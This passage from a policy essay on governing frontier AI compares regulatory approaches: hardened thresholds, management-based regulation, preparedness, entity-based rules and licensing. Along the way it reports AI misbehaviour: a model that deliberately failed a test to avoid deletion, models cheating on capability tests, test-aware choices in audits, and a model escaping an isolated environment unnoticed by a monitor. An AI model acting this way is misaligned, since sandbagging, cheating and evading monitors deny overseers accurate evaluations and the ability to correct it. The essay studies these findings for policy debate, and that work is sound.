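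Researchers could measure the effect of suspicion by comparing runs with and without it. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The online critic cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how far those choices changed, or in which direction. Without such estimates, the 96 per cent figure makes the assessment less certain but does not show whether it is too kind or too harsh.

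AISI's December results on monitoring are easier to interpret and more worrying. It asked models to break out of an isolated test environment while a monitor watched their actions. In the most weakly defended version of the test, 45 per cent of attempts by Mythos 5.2, running with its safeguards off, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 of every 100 runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor nearly always caught the most complicated escapes. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A safety argument that relied on monitoring in 2025 may no longer hold for a 2026 model.

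### Harden the thresholds

Some researchers and officials think the present method is sound but too lenient. They would have a public authority set the thresholds, have outsiders run the tests, and build in a margin for error. This would end the odd arrangement in which companies decide how much risk to other people's lives is acceptable, and it would make competitors' frameworks comparable.

But a capability threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it, and those tests can be wrong in both directions. IAPS describes a model that worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test to avoid being deleted. UK AISI has caught models cheating in its capability tests, and says its counts of such cases are lower bounds. An authority could respond by treating every model as over the threshold unless tests rule it out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But tests will rule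 out fewer models as models improve, so the threshold would soon stop distinguishing between them.

### Leash the developer

The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum doubt that fixed limits suit AI at all. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they argue that a regulator can test an AI braking system against a standard for brakes, but that a general-purpose model has too many uses and changes too quickly for a fixed standard. They recommend management-based regulation, under which the law makes each company plan for what could go wrong, follow its plan, keep records and update them. Auditors or officials could inspect the result. They reason that companies know their own models better than any official does, so the law should make them use that knowledge.

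They would apply stricter requirements to more dangerous models. A model that had leaked private data before might need more frequent monitoring, or even official approval of its maker's plan. Specific rules could supplement this approach, such as one requiring chatbots to offer a crisis hotline to users who ask about harming themselves. The Code of Practice already works largely this way.

Their evidence comes from other industries. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that made factories write prevention plans, and food poisoning fell after regulators required food companies to plan for contamination. They acknowledge that success elsewhere is "never guaranteed". Requiring such plans helps only if someone can see whether they work. Officials could do that by counting poisonings, but nobody can count pandemics that have not happened. In 2026 Anthropic was close to an ideal example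 of this approach, with written policies, tests, records and published reviews. It still chose the worse version of Mythos 5 because its tests could not show which version was worse.

### Prepare for black swans

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that lawmakers concentrate on immediate harms such as biased lending and neglect unlikely catastrophes that would affect a whole society. Developers have little reason to guard against these catastrophes, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", which draws on public health, climate policy and financial regulation, where governments plan for disasters that may never happen.

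This fits the minister's problem better than an average does. A city can decide to plan for an epidemic without knowing its exact probability, and many preparations work whatever the cause. Laboratories that can make vaccines quickly would help against a natural disease as much as an engineered one.

But preparedness has no natural stopping point. If unlikely disasters deserve funding because of their size, anyone who can describe a large enough disaster has a claim on the budget, even if no evidence for it ever appears. Public health officials can at least use past epidemics to judge how many hospital beds are enough. There is no such record for loss of control over AI, and preparations such as vaccine factories would not help with it.

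### Regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes that the law apply to companies rather than to particular models. The law might apply to a firm once its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. The firm's duties would then cover everything it does, including training, security and its internal use of unreleased models.

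The Hugging Face incident supports them because there was no product to classify. A company-wide rule also avoids arguments about whether an updated model is a new one. SB 53 moves in this direction with its revenue test and its requirement that developers assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models.

A spending or revenue trigger covers today's leading developers, but the danger may come from others. In 2025, DeepSeek showed how capable a model from a cheaper training run could be. A revenue trigger would also miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. And once a company publishes a model for free download, a rule that applies to the company no longer reaches the people using the model. Lowering the trigger would cover more of the developers who might pose a danger, but also many firms that don't.

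### Ask permission first

The remaining answer is to reverse the burden of proof. Nuclear operators need a licence before they start a reactor, and in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that the most capable models should need one too. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading developers did. Anthropic's September report supports a milder version of a pause, a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing development so that safety research can keep up.

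The case for licensing rests on the lack of time to react. If the first serious mistake might be irreversible, regulators cannot learn from mistakes as they did with heart valves and asbestos. Licensing also changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Code, a developer that finds no clear evidence of danger may go ahead, but a licence applicant that could not prove its model either safe or dangerous would have to wait.

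Opponents reply that if one country or company pauses, less careful rivals will take the lead, and that governments have no reliable way to check that everyone has stopped. Officials could count chips in large data centres, but developers keep learning to do more with fewer. Licensing has a different problem, because the licensing office would need a standard for approving models. It would be using much the same tests that missed the trouble with Mythos 5. If it required better tests before approving any model, the licence would amount to a pause until someone worked out how to write them.
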